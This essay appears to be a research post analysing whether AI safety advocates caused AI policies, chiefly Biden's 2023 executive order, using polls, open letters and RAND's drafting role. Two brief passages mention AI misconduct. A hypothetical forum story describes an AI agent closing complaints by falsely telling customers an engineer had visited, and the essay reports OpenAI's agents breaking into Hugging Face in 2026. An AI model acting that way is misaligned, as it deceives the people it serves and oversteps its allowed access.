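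Asking what would have happened without each possible cause of an AI policy, one at a time, can be misleading. If public alarm and company warnings were each enough to make a government act, removing just one would not have stopped the policy, so both look irrelevant. Removing both together exposes the error. If both came from the same source, such as an organisation that stirred up the alarm and advised the companies, removing that source might also have stopped the policy.

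More commonly, one cause produces the outcome, but another would have produced something similar in its absence. Suppose an advocacy group drafts a reporting rule, and civil servants would otherwise have written a similar one two months later. The group caused the rule in the everyday sense that its draft became the text, but it was necessary only for getting such a rule two months sooner. Arguments about credit often go in circles because one side is talking about who did the work and the other about what would have happened without them.

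Advocates can matter a good deal even when a law would have passed without them, because they can make it pass sooner. If the 20% and 50% in the invented example are the chances of passing a law in each year after the shock, a country without advocates waits five years on average, and a country with them waits two. After ten years, 89% of the countries without advocates have a law, compared with more than 99% of the others. Anyone who looked only at whether a law existed by then would see a small difference and miss the three-year difference in average waiting time. Three years is a long time in AI, since models released in 2026 can do far more than those released in 2023.

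The calculation assumes that the yearly chance of passing a law stays the same, whereas the idea of a policy window is that the chance is higher for a limited time. If attention lasts for two years and then collapses, 36% of the countries without advocates pass a law in time, compared with 75% of those with them. The rest may have to wait for another shock, so a lack of advocates can mean no law rather than a late one. Whether advocates changed when a policy passed or whether it passed at all therefore depends partly on how long the window would have stayed open, and on whether later events would have opened another. AI companies release striking new models every few months, so a second window is more likely than it would be after an earthquake.

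### Reading the documents

Evidence about a single case comes mostly from process tracing, which tests a causal claim by checking for the documents, dates and decisions that would be expected if it were true. The tests usually go by the names the political scientist Stephen Van Evera gave them. A hoop test looks for evidence that should exist if the claim is true. Its absence nearly rules the claim out, but its presence proves little. A smoking-gun test looks for evidence that would be very surprising if the claim were false. Finding it nearly proves the claim, but not finding it means little, because most true claims leave no such evidence.

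The table applies a hoop test and a smoking-gun test to the claim that advocates were necessary for a particular clause. It also includes a piece of evidence that is neither. Every row starts with a 50% belief in the claim, and the likelihoods are invented.

| Evidence | How likely if advocates were necessary | How likely if they weren't | Belief if found | Belief if absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
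| Hoop: advocates were in touch with the drafters before the clause appeared | 95% | 60% | 61% | 11% |
| Smoking gun: an email from a drafter who planned to cut the clause until an advocate's memo arrived | 30% | 2% | 94% | 42% |
| The clause matches earlier text by advocates | 80% | 40% | 67% | 25% |

Matching text is the kind of evidence that researchers find most often, and the last row shows how much it can tell them. If 50 of 100 clauses needed advocates, and a match turns up for 80% of those and 40% of the others, then 40 clauses that needed advocates have a match, as do 20 that didn't. A match therefore raises the probability that a clause needed advocates from 50% to 67% (40 of 60). This is useful evidence, but it leaves a one in three chance that the clause would have been there anyway.

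The 40%, which may look high, reflects the fact that officials in a hurry copy whatever text is available, including text for things they have already decided to do. Matching wording is good evidence of where a clause came from, but much weaker evidence that the clause would have been left out without that source.

Several discoveries would make the match even weaker evidence. Advocates and officials may both have borrowed from an older source, such as a technical standard or a company's published policy. The wording may be what anyone in the field would have used. An advocacy group may have published so many proposals that one of them was bound to resemble the final law. Or officials may have told the group what they planned, and the group then recommended it in public. If such considerations raise the chance of a match without the advocates' influence from 40% to 70%, the probability that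 they influenced the law falls to 53%, and the match is almost worthless as evidence. An odd feature that nobody else had proposed, such as an unusual number or a drafting mistake, is stronger evidence of influence. If it had only a 5% chance of appearing without the advocates, finding it raises the probability to 94%.

The starting belief matters as much as the evidence. Someone who thought there was a 20% chance that the advocates were necessary should move to 33% after seeing the match, and someone who started at 80% should move to 89%. Both have updated correctly, but they still disagree. A second match should move them further only if it is independent of the first, so three think-tank papers by people who share an office and a funder may count as one piece of evidence.

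Interviews carry a similar risk. Advocates have reason to tell donors that they made the difference. Journalists hostile to them have reason to agree, because a secretive network makes a better story if it is powerful. Officials like to say that they made up their own minds. A statement is stronger evidence when it goes against the speaker's interest, for example when a campaigner admits that a minister had already decided, or when an opponent of a bill complains that a particular person rescued it.

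### Comparing places and times

Researchers can also look at what countries did when they had the shock but few advocates, or advocates but no shock. In the invented example, this would mean filling in the other cells of the table with real cases. This is the only method that observes something like the counterfactual directly, but it has serious problems when applied to AI policy.

There are too few cases to isolate a cause by comparing them. Seven candidate causes, each present or absent, give 128 possible combinations, and only four policies are in dispute. Any two governments that differ in their advocates will also differ in their constitutions, technology companies and much else. The effect of ChatGPT's release is also hard to isolate because it reached almost every country in the same week, so the only cases without it are from before the release.

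Comparing one country before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022 keeps its constitution the same, but advocacy changed over the same period. Open Philanthropy's large grant to RAND came in the spring of 2023, and safety organisations found it much easier to get meetings once their subject was in the news. Part of the advocacy in 2023 was therefore a result of the release, and a simple before-and-after comparison can't separate their effects. Advocates may also look more effective than they are if they concentrate on governments that already seem willing to act, because those governments would pass more laws anyway.

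Comparisons between countries can also mislead because governments copy each other. Suppose advocates persuaded one country to found a safety institute, and ten others with no advocates of their own imitated it. A researcher who counted countries would find ten institutes without advocates and only one with them, and would conclude that institutes appear without advocacy, even though all eleven depended on the advocates in the first country. The opposite error would occur if the ten countries had campaigners who claimed credit for institutes founded mainly because of the example abroad. California's compute threshold is the same as the one in the revoked federal order, so those two policies are not independent observations either.

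Comparison works better on a smaller scale, and the counterfactual is easiest to establish for the content of a single law. A law passes through several drafts and contains dozens of clauses, only some of which safety advocates cared about. The politics of the country and the state of the technology are the same for all of these clauses. If the ones advocates cared about survived when similar ones were cut, and if changes followed their interventions by days or weeks, that is good evidence that advocates influenced the law's content. It provides little evidence about whether there would have been a law at all.

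### What to look for in each case

Five observations would help most with the four policies:

- Plans that officials made before advocates reached them. A dated commitment to act, from a government that had heard little from safety organisations, suggests that the policy would have existed anyway.
- The earliest source of the distinctive parts, such as a compute threshold or a duty to report safety tests, and whether companies, standards bodies or civil servants had proposed the same thing independently.
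- The rival draft. If advocates for civil rights or consumers had a proposal ready, it is the best available picture of what the policy would have contained without the safety advocates.
- Moments when the policy nearly failed or nearly lost a provision, and who intervened. A rescue at the last minute is more informative than years of friendly meetings.
- What happened after attention faded or the government changed, and whether the people defending the policy were advocates, companies that had already complied with it, or the staff of an institution it had created.

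## Were public alarm and company warnings independent of the advocates?

Barnett's argument that regulation would have come by default depends on the public being frightened, scientists being worried and companies asking for rules. If safety advocates helped bring those things about, then imagining a world without the advocates but with the same fear and warnings understates their influence. But people feared thinking machines long before there was an AI safety movement, so it would also be wrong to credit the movement with all of voters' worries about AI in 2023.

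### Attention from November 2022 to mid-2023

Most of the early rise in news coverage came from product releases. On a set of news sites that includes Fox News, Forbes and BuzzFeed, articles about AI rose from an average of 132 a month in the half-year before ChatGPT's release to 842 a month afterwards, according to *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024). *Mapping ChatGPT in Mainstream Media to Unravel Jobs and Diversity Challenges* (2023) reports that headlines multiplied from December 2022 to March 2023 and connects the growth to Microsoft's new Bing, GPT-4 and Google's Bard chatbot. Coverage had therefore been climbing for months before the advocates' first big public move, the Future of Life Institute's pause letter, which is dated 22 March, the day after Google released Bard.

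Legislators had been talking about AI more and more for years. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2023* (2023) found that mentions of AI in the proceedings of 81 countries' legislatures had grown nearly 6.5 times since 2016, or about 37% a year. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2024* (2024) counted 2,175 mentions in 2023, up from 1,247 in 2022. At the earlier average rate, there would have been about 1,700, so roughly half of the increase in 2023 went beyond the old trend, though growth surely varied from year to year. Members of the US Congress proposed 181 AI bills in 2023, compared with 88 the year before. None of these counts distinguishes between concerns about AI, such as extinction and its use in school essays.

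The best series on public opinion comes from Pew Research Center (2026), which since 2021 has asked Americans, in nearly the same words, whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. In mid-December 2022, two weeks after ChatGPT's release, 38% were more concerned than excited, almost the same as a year earlier. By early August 2023 the share had risen to 52%. Pew samples the whole adult population, so its result can't be explained by sceptical newcomers joining the discussion, which Rauchfleisch and colleagues found was the main reason the mood soured on Twitter. Pew Research Center's *Growing public concern about the role of artificial intelligence in daily life* (2023) shows concern rising by 16 points among people who had heard a lot about AI and by 19 points among those who had heard a little, so tens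 of millions of people must have changed their minds.

A lot happened between the two surveys that might have changed them:

| Date in 2023 | Event | Who was behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Early February | Microsoft launches its Bing chatbot | A company, with a product |
| 14 March | OpenAI releases GPT-4 | A company, with a product |
| 21 March | Google releases Bard | A company, with a product |
| 22 March | Open letter calls for a six-month pause | Safety advocates |
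| 1 May | News breaks that Geoffrey Hinton has left Google | A scientist |
| 16 May | Sam Altman testifies to the Senate | A company, asking for rules |
| 30 May | One-sentence statement on extinction risk | Safety advocates, with company heads signing |

Pew ran its surveys before and after all seven events, but not between them, so they can't show which events mattered. No explanation easily accounts for the later results. Models improved enormously over the next three years and the advocates kept campaigning, but the share of worried Americans stayed between 50% and 52%. Concern is still rising among adults under 30, however, while for older people most of the increase came in the first two years after 2021 (Pew Research Center, 2026). For most adults, the increase in concern looks like a single reaction to learning that AI had arrived.

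Monmouth University (2023) comes closer to separating the causes because it polled 805 Americans by telephone in the last week of January 2023, after ChatGPT's release but before everything in the table. It found 55% at least somewhat worried that AI could threaten the existence of the human race, up from 44% on the same question in 2015. It also found 55% in favour of a federal agency to regulate AI. The open letters can't have caused these results, since neither had been published yet.

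It's less clear that ChatGPT caused the rise. It could have come at any time in the eight years between the polls, as earlier warnings about AI and several films spread. People who followed AI news closely were about as worried as people who had heard little or nothing, so many of them probably got the idea from the general culture. Respondents' views on other dangers had hardly changed, with 73% expecting thinking machines to hurt jobs and the economy, compared with 72% in 2015. AI products do seem to have changed people's sense of what AI can do. Stony Brook University's *What Does the American Public Really Think of AI?* (2024) reports that Americans had more confidence in AI's abilities in 2023 than in 2021.

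Answers to questions about extinction may also not reflect firm opinions. Monmouth found that 61% of people aged 55 and over were worried, compared with 46% of those under 35. Ten weeks later, YouGov found the reverse, with 60% of adults under 30 concerned that AI would end the human race, compared with 30% of those 65 and over. The two pollsters used different wording and methods, but the age pattern wouldn't normally reverse if opinions were settled. Overall, 46% of YouGov's respondents were concerned about AI ending humanity, while a quarter were concerned about an alien invasion. AI ranked fifth of nine possible causes, behind nuclear weapons, world war, pandemics and climate change.

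### Which dangers people raised

People's own writing is a better guide than polls to the kind of alarm they felt. Rauchfleisch and colleagues collected tweets about ChatGPT from the day of its release to 1 February 2023, before the open letters could have influenced the reaction. They sorted the tweets by attitude to ChatGPT using a language model, which was right 87% of the time when they checked by hand. Just over half of the tweets were neutral, 31% were positive and fewer than a fifth were negative. One burst of anger followed a tweet of 10 December, in which a user described making and publishing a children's book with AI tools. Writers, editors and art directors replied that this devalued creative work.

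Rauchfleisch and colleagues also found that users in more individualistic countries joined the discussion sooner and were more negative, though these effects were small. They didn't sort the tweets by topic, so we can't tell from their study how many users feared extinction. Still, the main reaction in those two months was curiosity, and the complaints they describe were mostly about work and ethics.

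In *Setting the AI Agenda*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2024) studied a smaller debate over a much longer period. They searched the opinion pages of Swedish newspapers from January 2000 to October 2023, found 318 pieces that mentioned AI, and kept the 74 that were really about it. An economist, a computer scientist and a political scientist divided these up and recorded whether each piece's main argument was about a short-term risk (a concrete problem now or in the near future), a long-term risk (a hypothetical or existential one) or no risk.

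The number of pieces rose sharply from January 2023, much more steeply for short-term risks than for long-term ones. Academics wrote 31 of the 74 pieces, company authors 15 and politicians 14, so Bruinsma and colleagues conclude that academics were leading the debate. They don't separate authorship before and after ChatGPT's release, so we can't tell from the study whether the release changed who led.

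Only 11 of the pieces were about long-term risk. No politician wrote one, and neither did anyone from a non-governmental organisation. Computer scientists wrote 13 pieces about short-term risks and none about long-term ones, while all four long-term pieces by mathematicians came from the same person. The sample is small, and the three readers apparently didn't check how often they would have agreed. (Some of the published totals are also off by one or two.)

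Even so, if ChatGPT alone had been enough to make well-informed people fear for humanity's survival, we would expect some of Sweden's computer scientists to have said so in the newspapers, but they mostly wrote about problems such as bias and unreliable systems. The warnings of catastrophe came from a handful of people, mostly academics in other fields. Their alarm did not depend on the pause letter, though, since a piece in February 2023 had already accused the leading AI companies of playing Russian roulette.

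### The two open letters

Max Tegmark, a Swedish physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, started the pause letter. According to *Generative AI Adoption in Postsecondary Education, AI Hype, and ChatGPT's Launch* (2025), the letter called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than a thousand people signed within days, including the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Elon Musk, who had given the institute money and co-founded OpenAI, signed too. No major laboratory paused. Timnit Gebru and her colleagues at the DAIR Institute, which studies the harms of AI, published a reply asking for attention to concrete short-term risks instead.

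In May, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It included no policy proposal, so people who disagreed about what to do could sign it. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), hundreds of researchers and industry leaders signed, including Hinton, Bengio and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

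In April 2023, YouGov tested whether the pause letter influenced the public by randomly dividing 1,000 Americans into three groups and asking each about a six-month pause in a different way. When the question didn't mention the letter, 57% supported a pause. When it described the letter and the fears it raised, 61% did, and when it added the critics' arguments, 60% did. With about 330 people in each group, a four-point difference could easily be chance, but the experiment could also have missed a ten-point effect. It also can't measure any influence the letter had already had through the news, and YouGov only asked about a six-month pause because the letter had proposed one.

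Support for the extinction statement was high too. In a July 2023 YouGov poll for the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, 70% of American voters agreed with the statement's exact wording. Nobody had polled voters on that wording before May, so the poll can't show that the statement changed any minds. A Reuters/Ipsos poll in May, reported by Business Insider, found that 61% of Americans called AI a threat to humanity. That is higher than YouGov's 46% in April, but the questions were different, so the gap doesn't measure an increase.

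The evidence about officials is scattered but more direct. In April 2023, twelve members of the European Parliament working on the AI Act answered the pause letter with one of their own. They rejected its more alarming claims but agreed that AI needed urgent political attention. In September, Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, quoted the extinction statement in her annual speech to the Parliament. These politicians were clearly responding to the letter and the statement as well as to the products.

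However, people can quote a statement without changing course because of it, and the twelve members were already writing an AI law. Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, met the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic on 24 May 2023, six days before the extinction statement came out, and his government's account of the meeting listed "existential threats" among the risks they discussed.

### Hinton and Altman

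Geoffrey Hinton, who did much of the early work on the neural networks behind modern AI, left Google in the spring of 2023 so that he could talk about the dangers of AI without considering the effect on the company. He told the *New York Times* that he used to think AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer did.

Hinton's case is a partial test of Siebe Rozendal's suggestion that years of groundwork by effective altruists prepared eminent scientists to speak out. Hinton already knew the argument that superintelligent machines could be dangerous. In 2015 he discussed it at a London meeting with Nick Bostrom, the Oxford philosopher whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) had made it famous. *The New Yorker* reported at the time that Hinton expected such machines to take decades. By his own account, the performance of the new models changed his mind about the timing.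 So he knew the argument before he became alarmed, but advocates don't seem to have prompted the alarm.

Some Americans in the policy debate listened to Hinton in particular. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024) quotes one who said the country couldn't afford to ignore the worries of "Hinton or others" about the end of humanity.

Altman testified to a Senate subcommittee two weeks after Hinton's departure became news. He asked for a new agency to license the most capable models, and for independent audits. The chairman, Richard Blumenthal, quoted Altman's 2015 statement that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, then suggested that Altman may have meant the effect on jobs. Altman answered about jobs, until another witness, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, pointed out that he still hadn't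 named his worst fear.

### Where the companies' fears came from

Altman wrote the sentence Blumenthal read out before OpenAI existed, in a blog post that recommended Bostrom's book. A few days later, he called in a second post for governments to regulate such machines. In February 2023 he wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had got many people interested in advanced AI, helped DeepMind find funding and been critical in the decision to start OpenAI.

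The advocates and the companies also shared funders. Jaan Tallinn, another co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, invested early in DeepMind and led Anthropic's first large funding round, in which Moskovitz also took part. Anthropic's founders had worked at OpenAI, several of them on safety. All three chief executives who signed the extinction statement therefore led companies with early ties to the safety community.

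A thought experiment from the AI safety forums describes a quiet timeline without this influence. Yudkowsky never talks to Bostrom, Altman or DeepMind's Demis Hassabis, Hinton never worries about AI, and nobody founds DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic. Google, Microsoft and some Chinese firms still build language models, but later, and they sell them as dull office software. When a telephone company's AI agent learns to close complaints by falsely telling customers that an engineer has already visited, the company apologises and the incident has little lasting effect on the market. By 2026, governments are regulating AI in response to individual scandals. A transport regulator demands human review of systems that make too many commitments per hour, and a financial regulator requires firms to trace a model's factual claims to a source.

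The story's author says it isn't evidence, but it gives a concrete picture of what "regulation by default" might mean if the safety movement had never existed. Governments in the story regulate AI without singling out the most powerful models.

One reader replied that a world without Yudkowsky, Bostrom or anyone like them would probably look much more like ours, perhaps six months to a year behind. Philosophy courses already covered thinking machines, robot takeovers were standard in science fiction, and writers such as Ray Kurzweil were predicting when computers would match people. The history of computing supports this reply even better, because it shows that capable people can reach this worry without a movement to teach it to them. Alan Turing said in 1951 that we should expect machines to take control at some stage, and the statistician I. J. Good described an "intelligence explosion"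 in 1965.

Experts who saw the same models often disagreed about the danger. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio and was Meta's chief AI scientist, dismissed it. The reader who expected a similar world without the advocates also conceded that people would pay less attention to doom, which is the difference that matters most for policy. It seems likely that somebody at a leading laboratory would still have been worried by 2023, but much less likely that the heads of three leading laboratories would all have signed a statement about extinction.

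Another explanation for the companies' warnings is self-interest. A company that warns that its product might one day overpower humanity is also telling investors that the product is extremely powerful, and a rich company can get a licence more easily than a new one can. In October 2023 Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the research group Google Brain, said that large technology companies were using the fear of extinction to get rules that would burden their competitors, and LeCun made a similar accusation against Altman, Hassabis and Anthropic's Dario Amodei. OpenAI's lobbying that year in Brussels for lighter duties fits this charge.

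On the other hand, Altman had been calling for regulation since before he had OpenAI to protect, and many of the academics who signed the extinction statement had no product to sell. Altman could also have sincerely believed in the danger and still preferred the remedy that suited OpenAI.

If companies issued the warnings for commercial reasons, the warnings were more independent of the advocates, because the companies would have had the same motive without them. But businesses usually promote a risky product by saying it is safe. A company that wanted to impress investors or hold back its rivals had more ordinary arguments, such as competition with China. Companies could use extinction as an argument in 2023 partly because a community of writers and researchers had spent two decades making the idea respectable.

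### Demonstrations or outspoken people

Safety researchers disagree about what moved opinion in Washington. In one forum discussion, a participant recalled that people worried about AI had mostly tried to influence Washington quietly from the inside, until ChatGPT shifted the "Overton window", the range of views people can express without seeming extreme. The participant thought a few principled people could have a large influence by speaking openly.

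Another participant replied that ChatGPT was a public demonstration of what AI could do, so the shift is evidence that groups respond to facts and only weak evidence that brave individuals matter. The two open letters would be a better test of whether they do. The second participant thought the extinction statement had a good amount of effect but admitted not knowing how much. Even if the letters changed the conversation, officials may just have learned from them that many experts were worried, which would explain the change without any special courage.

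The news and polling data support the second participant's view of what got people's attention, and so does a more recent event. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Leong (2026), in *What should the EA community be doing now*, wrote that the hack had reopened a window of opportunity that had not lasted after ChatGPT's launch. Years of public warnings in between had apparently not kept it open.

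Direct evidence on outspoken people is scarce. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports on 89 people surveyed before and after an event at Harvard. The share who strongly agreed with a statement about extinction risk from AI rose from 73% to 85%. But the study had no comparison group, and 93% of respondents had agreed at least somewhat before the event, compared with about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in another survey. The event seems to have strengthened the views of people who were already convinced.

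But people can interpret the same demonstration differently. LeCun and Hinton drew opposite conclusions from the same technology, and Blumenthal thought first of jobs. One participant in the forum discussion reported that when politicians hear that experts see a risk of extinction, some ask whether the experts also want to stop. Those politicians have already seen the demonstration and want experts to tell them how to respond to it.

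### How much of the alarm was independent

The answer depends on how much else the baseline removes from history along with the advocates. The narrow baseline removes only the organisations' policy work. Without that work, neither open letter would have appeared, and European politicians would have had no statement to quote. But most of the news coverage would have remained, and probably most of the unease that Pew measured. More than half of Americans had already told Monmouth pollsters that they worried about AI's risk to human existence. Hinton would presumably still have left Google, and Altman would still have had reasons to ask for licences. Officials would have heard warnings of catastrophe from some famous scientists and executives, but they would not have had hundreds of signatures showing that the worry was common among experts.

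A wider baseline also removes Yudkowsky's and Bostrom's writing and the early investments. If ChatGPT had still appeared, people would still have worried about jobs, cheating and fake news articles, but companies might have warned about other things or not at all. This baseline is fair for judging what the safety movement has done since it began, but less useful for judging the policy campaigns, because a funder deciding in 2022 whether to pay for them could not have undone that history.

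Barnett was mostly right that the alarm would have happened anyway, if we remove only the advocates' policy work. But the public's worry, which was the part of the alarm most independent of the advocates, was also the vaguest, and this weakens his argument. The public could have supported a law about layoffs, deepfakes or frontier models. The people who told governments to worry about the most powerful models in particular were mostly advocates, or scientists and executives who had known the advocates' arguments for years.

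## Would there have been an executive order in 2023?

The White House had a policy on AI before ChatGPT existed. In October 2022 its Office of Science and Technology Policy published the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a nonbinding document that set out five principles for automated systems. The systems should be safe and effective, shouldn't discriminate, and should protect people's data. Whoever uses one should say so and explain its results, and people should be able to choose a human instead.

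Ben Buchanan, Biden's special adviser on AI, said at an event transcribed in CSIS's *International AI Policy* (2024) that the executive order made much of the administration's earlier vision more concrete. If so, some sort of order may have been likely even before ChatGPT's release. But he was responding to a question about whether the administration had changed course on AI, so he had a reason to stress continuity.

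### From the Blueprint to the signing

In March 2023 Arati Prabhakar, the director of the science office, took a laptop into the Oval Office to show Biden what the new models could do. Varanasi (2024) retells her account in *Biden used ChatGPT for the first time. Here's how that went*. They asked ChatGPT to explain a lawsuit between Delaware and New Jersey to a first grader, and also asked for a Supreme Court brief, a song in the style of Bruce Springsteen and a picture of Biden's dog. Biden said he couldn't believe what it could do, and later asked his staff to deal with the risks.

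At a meeting with his science advisers in early April, President Biden said that technology companies must address the risks of their products to society, the economy and national security (Miller, 2023, *Biden warns tech execs that they must 'address the risks to society'*). Bruce Reed, his deputy chief of staff, met the Center for Humane Technology, known for campaigning against the harms of social media. In May the heads of Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic came to the White House.

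On 21 July seven companies, including those four, made voluntary commitments there. They promised to test models before release, partly with outside experts, and to protect the models from theft. They also promised to share information about risks and to develop ways of marking AI-generated content. Biden signed the order on 30 October.

Work on an order may have begun well before the demonstration. According to Wake Up To Politics' *How Washington is taking on AI*, Reed started on one after Congress's latest technology bill failed in 2022. This account is second-hand, and the bill could have failed shortly before or after ChatGPT's release. If the account is roughly right, the demonstration sped up a project that Reed had already started.

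### What moved the president

The people around Biden mostly credited events. *Wired*'s 2024 profile of Prabhakar, which Magzter carries as *The Behind the Scenes Technowizardry of Arati Prabhakar*, attributes the whole effort to ChatGPT having "stunned the world". In Fortune's *White House science adviser says new safeguards against A.I. risks will be* (2023), Prabhakar said that Biden wanted to understand what AI was and how people used it, and then went straight to the consequences.

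*Biden signing new AI order requiring agencies and tech industry to quickly* (Boak and O'Brien, 2023) gives the fullest account. Reed told Boak and O'Brien that Biden was "as impressed and alarmed as anyone". Biden had seen fake images of himself and his dog, and had heard that three seconds of someone's voice could be used to fake an entire conversation. Jeff Zients, the chief of staff, recalled him saying that they couldn't move at a normal government pace. A meeting to review the final text was scheduled for 30 minutes but lasted 70, in the same week as a mass shooting in Maine and during the war between Israel and Hamas.

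Reed and the president also watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning* at Camp David, a film whose villain is a rogue AI that sinks a submarine. It came out in July, when the companies were about to announce their commitments, so it can't have started the process, and Reed didn't claim that it had. He said that if Biden hadn't already been worried, the film would have given him plenty more to worry about.

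These recollections come from staff who wanted the president to look curious and decisive and had no reason to mention outside help. They are still useful because they connect particular fears with particular clauses. Boak and O'Brien report that the fake images and sounds led Biden to make labelling and watermarking a priority, and that he wanted to protect older people from callers imitating their relatives. Nobody describes him asking for reports on models above a compute threshold. His alarm explains why he wanted an order quickly and why it covered synthetic content, but it explains little of the part that later became controversial.

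Biden also heard from people who were not safety advocates. Barack Obama spoke to him about AI in June and then advised his staff, according to NBC reporting relayed by The Blaze, and helped prepare the ground for the companies' commitments. *How Obama helped President Biden draft the AI executive order* (Landers and Barr, 2023) quotes aides as saying that Obama helped draft the policy. Labour and civil rights groups pressed the White House throughout. The American Civil Liberties Union was among those that met officials, and Biden told a gathering of civil society advocates in San Francisco to take as long as they needed.

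Presidents also issue orders on AI fairly readily. Gregory Allen, who interviewed Buchanan for CSIS, recalled that Trump's first-term orders on AI, issued years before ChatGPT, had dealt with safety and standards. Biden's order cites another of his orders, from February 2023, on racial equity. Congress was still in the early stages of debating AI, so an order was the quickest way for a president to be seen responding.

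Biden would very likely have signed some order on AI without the safety advocates. His staff had published a set of principles, his allies were asking for action, and he was personally alarmed. The date may have depended more on outsiders. Kamala Harris, the vice president, was due at Britain's AI safety summit two days after the signing, which gave the White House a good reason to finish the order. Without the summit, it might have come weeks or months later, so if safety advocates helped bring about the summit, they also had some influence on the date.

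### RAND's drafts and Open Philanthropy's money

Most of the evidence for advocates concerns who wrote section 4 of the order, which covers safety and security. In September 2024 Senator Ted Cruz (2024), the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, wrote to RAND's president, Jason Matheny, demanding that he explain RAND's part in the order. Cruz relied heavily on a Politico report from December 2023. According to that report, RAND staff had given the White House "substantial" written drafts, especially for section 4, and Matheny had said days before the signing that RAND was helping to draft the order.

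According to Cruz's paraphrase, RAND's spokesperson described a smaller role, in which RAND provided initial recommendations for some provisions. Cruz called this an attempt to minimise the work. The two versions are closer than he implied, since a think tank could easily deliver an initial recommendation as a written draft. In both, RAND supplied material, but neither shows how much of it the White House would have come up with anyway, or whether officials had already decided what they wanted when they asked for help.

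Cruz had his own reasons to make RAND look powerful. He presented the order as part of a campaign to censor Americans' speech, and he called Open Philanthropy the "charitable arm" of the AI companies, though its money came mainly from Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. These claims don't affect whether RAND wrote the drafts, but they are a reason to check his reading of the order against its text.

The dates of RAND's grants matter too. Open Philanthropy gave RAND $5.5 million to spend at Matheny's discretion, which he put into a training programme on technology policy and a research fund. Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation* (2023) dates a further gift of $10.5 million to October 2023. The funder's notice of that gift says it followed support given in April, so Politico's figure of over $15 million, mentioned earlier as a spring grant, may combine the two. Both gifts came from Open Philanthropy's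 programme on potential risks from advanced AI.

The first gift came in April, after Matheny had already started making proposals to Congress. On 8 March, in *Challenges to U.S. National Security and Competitiveness Posed by AI*, Matheny (2023) told a Senate committee to consider tracking where high-performance computing hardware goes and what people use it for. He can't have got that idea from the April gift, but the money may have given him more staff to develop it, as one would expect from a funder that already agreed with him. The second gift arrived in the month Biden signed the order, too late to pay for much of the drafting.

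Matheny's earlier career is harder to separate from the funder. He worked in the White House from March 2021 to June 2022, and while there he hired Buchanan from CSET, Matheny's former centre at Georgetown, which Open Philanthropy funded. He did this under a law that lets agencies borrow experts from universities. According to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026), Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary and benefits, but the federal government reimbursed the university for both every month.

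Buchanan replied that he had worked his whole career to ensure that the United States, not China, led the world in AI, and that the technology was safe, secure and trustworthy. He said he had followed every legal and ethics rule and had "answered only to President Biden and the senior White House staff". He added that both Biden and Trump had used the same law to hire AI experts. The Washington Examiner concedes that his ties to CSET don't show that its donors dictated his opinions, because donors often choose people who already share theirs.

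His history supports him on this. Allen remembered meeting him in about 2016 at Harvard, where he was writing a paper on machine learning for policymakers, and CSET didn't open until 2019. So Open Philanthropy didn't create his interest in AI, though by paying for CSET it may well have put him where Matheny could recruit him. Without that funding, the White House might have hired him from Harvard, or hired someone who cared more about face recognition.

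There is much less evidence about Horizon's fellows. Cruz pointed out that Matheny sat on Horizon's board and that Horizon had placed people at RAND, but he didn't name a fellow who wrote or rescued any clause of the order. Fellows probably did useful work in offices that dealt with the order, but that is a guess based on where they worked.

### Cruz's six recommendations

Cruz's most specific claim is that the order "captures all six" recommendations made to Congress by Jeff Alstott, a senior RAND official and another former member of Biden's White House staff. On 19 September 2023, in *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies*, Alstott (2023) gave senators the list on the left of this table.

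| Alstott's recommendation | The order |
|---|---|
| Owners of clusters with over 10,000 advanced chips must report them, secure them, and check who runs very large computations | Owners must report clusters above a set speed; Commerce must propose rules making cloud companies report foreign customers who train large models |
| Developers must protect models trained with over 10^26 operations from theft | Developers above the same threshold must report how they protect their models, but the order sets no standard |
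| Independent assessors must review these models before training, during it and before release, and unsafe ones could be held back | Developers must report the results of their own tests; nobody gets the power to hold back a model |
| A safe harbour lets companies and agencies share safety problems | An advisory board on AI and critical infrastructure, without a safe harbour |
| Gene synthesis companies must know who their customers are | Officials must write a screening framework, and federally funded researchers must buy from suppliers that follow it |
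| Suppliers must screen synthetic genes above a length such as 50 base pairs | The same framework, with no length stated |

The order touches most of Alstott's subjects but adopts few of his recommendations in full. The biggest difference is in the third row, where he wanted something like the Federal Aviation Administration's review of rocket launches and the order requires only paperwork. This may reflect legal limits more than disagreement with him, since a president can't easily set up a licensing system without Congress.

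The numbers also match only in part. Alstott's testimony and the order both set the threshold for models at 10^26 operations. For clusters, the order uses 10^20 operations a second. At a quadrillion operations a second for each chip, that means about 100,000 chips, ten times as many as Alstott proposed. A cluster of that size running at full capacity would do 10^26 operations in just under twelve days, so the order's two figures are consistent with each other. The order also sets a threshold a thousand times lower, 10^23 operations, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Alstott's testimony doesn't include it, so someone else was contributing too.

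Even a perfect match between Alstott's testimony and the executive order would have been weak evidence that RAND shaped the order, because he testified less than six weeks before Biden signed it. White House staff had been working on it for months by then, apparently with RAND's help. The dates are consistent with Alstott telling senators what RAND had given the White House, or what the White House had told RAND it was going to do.

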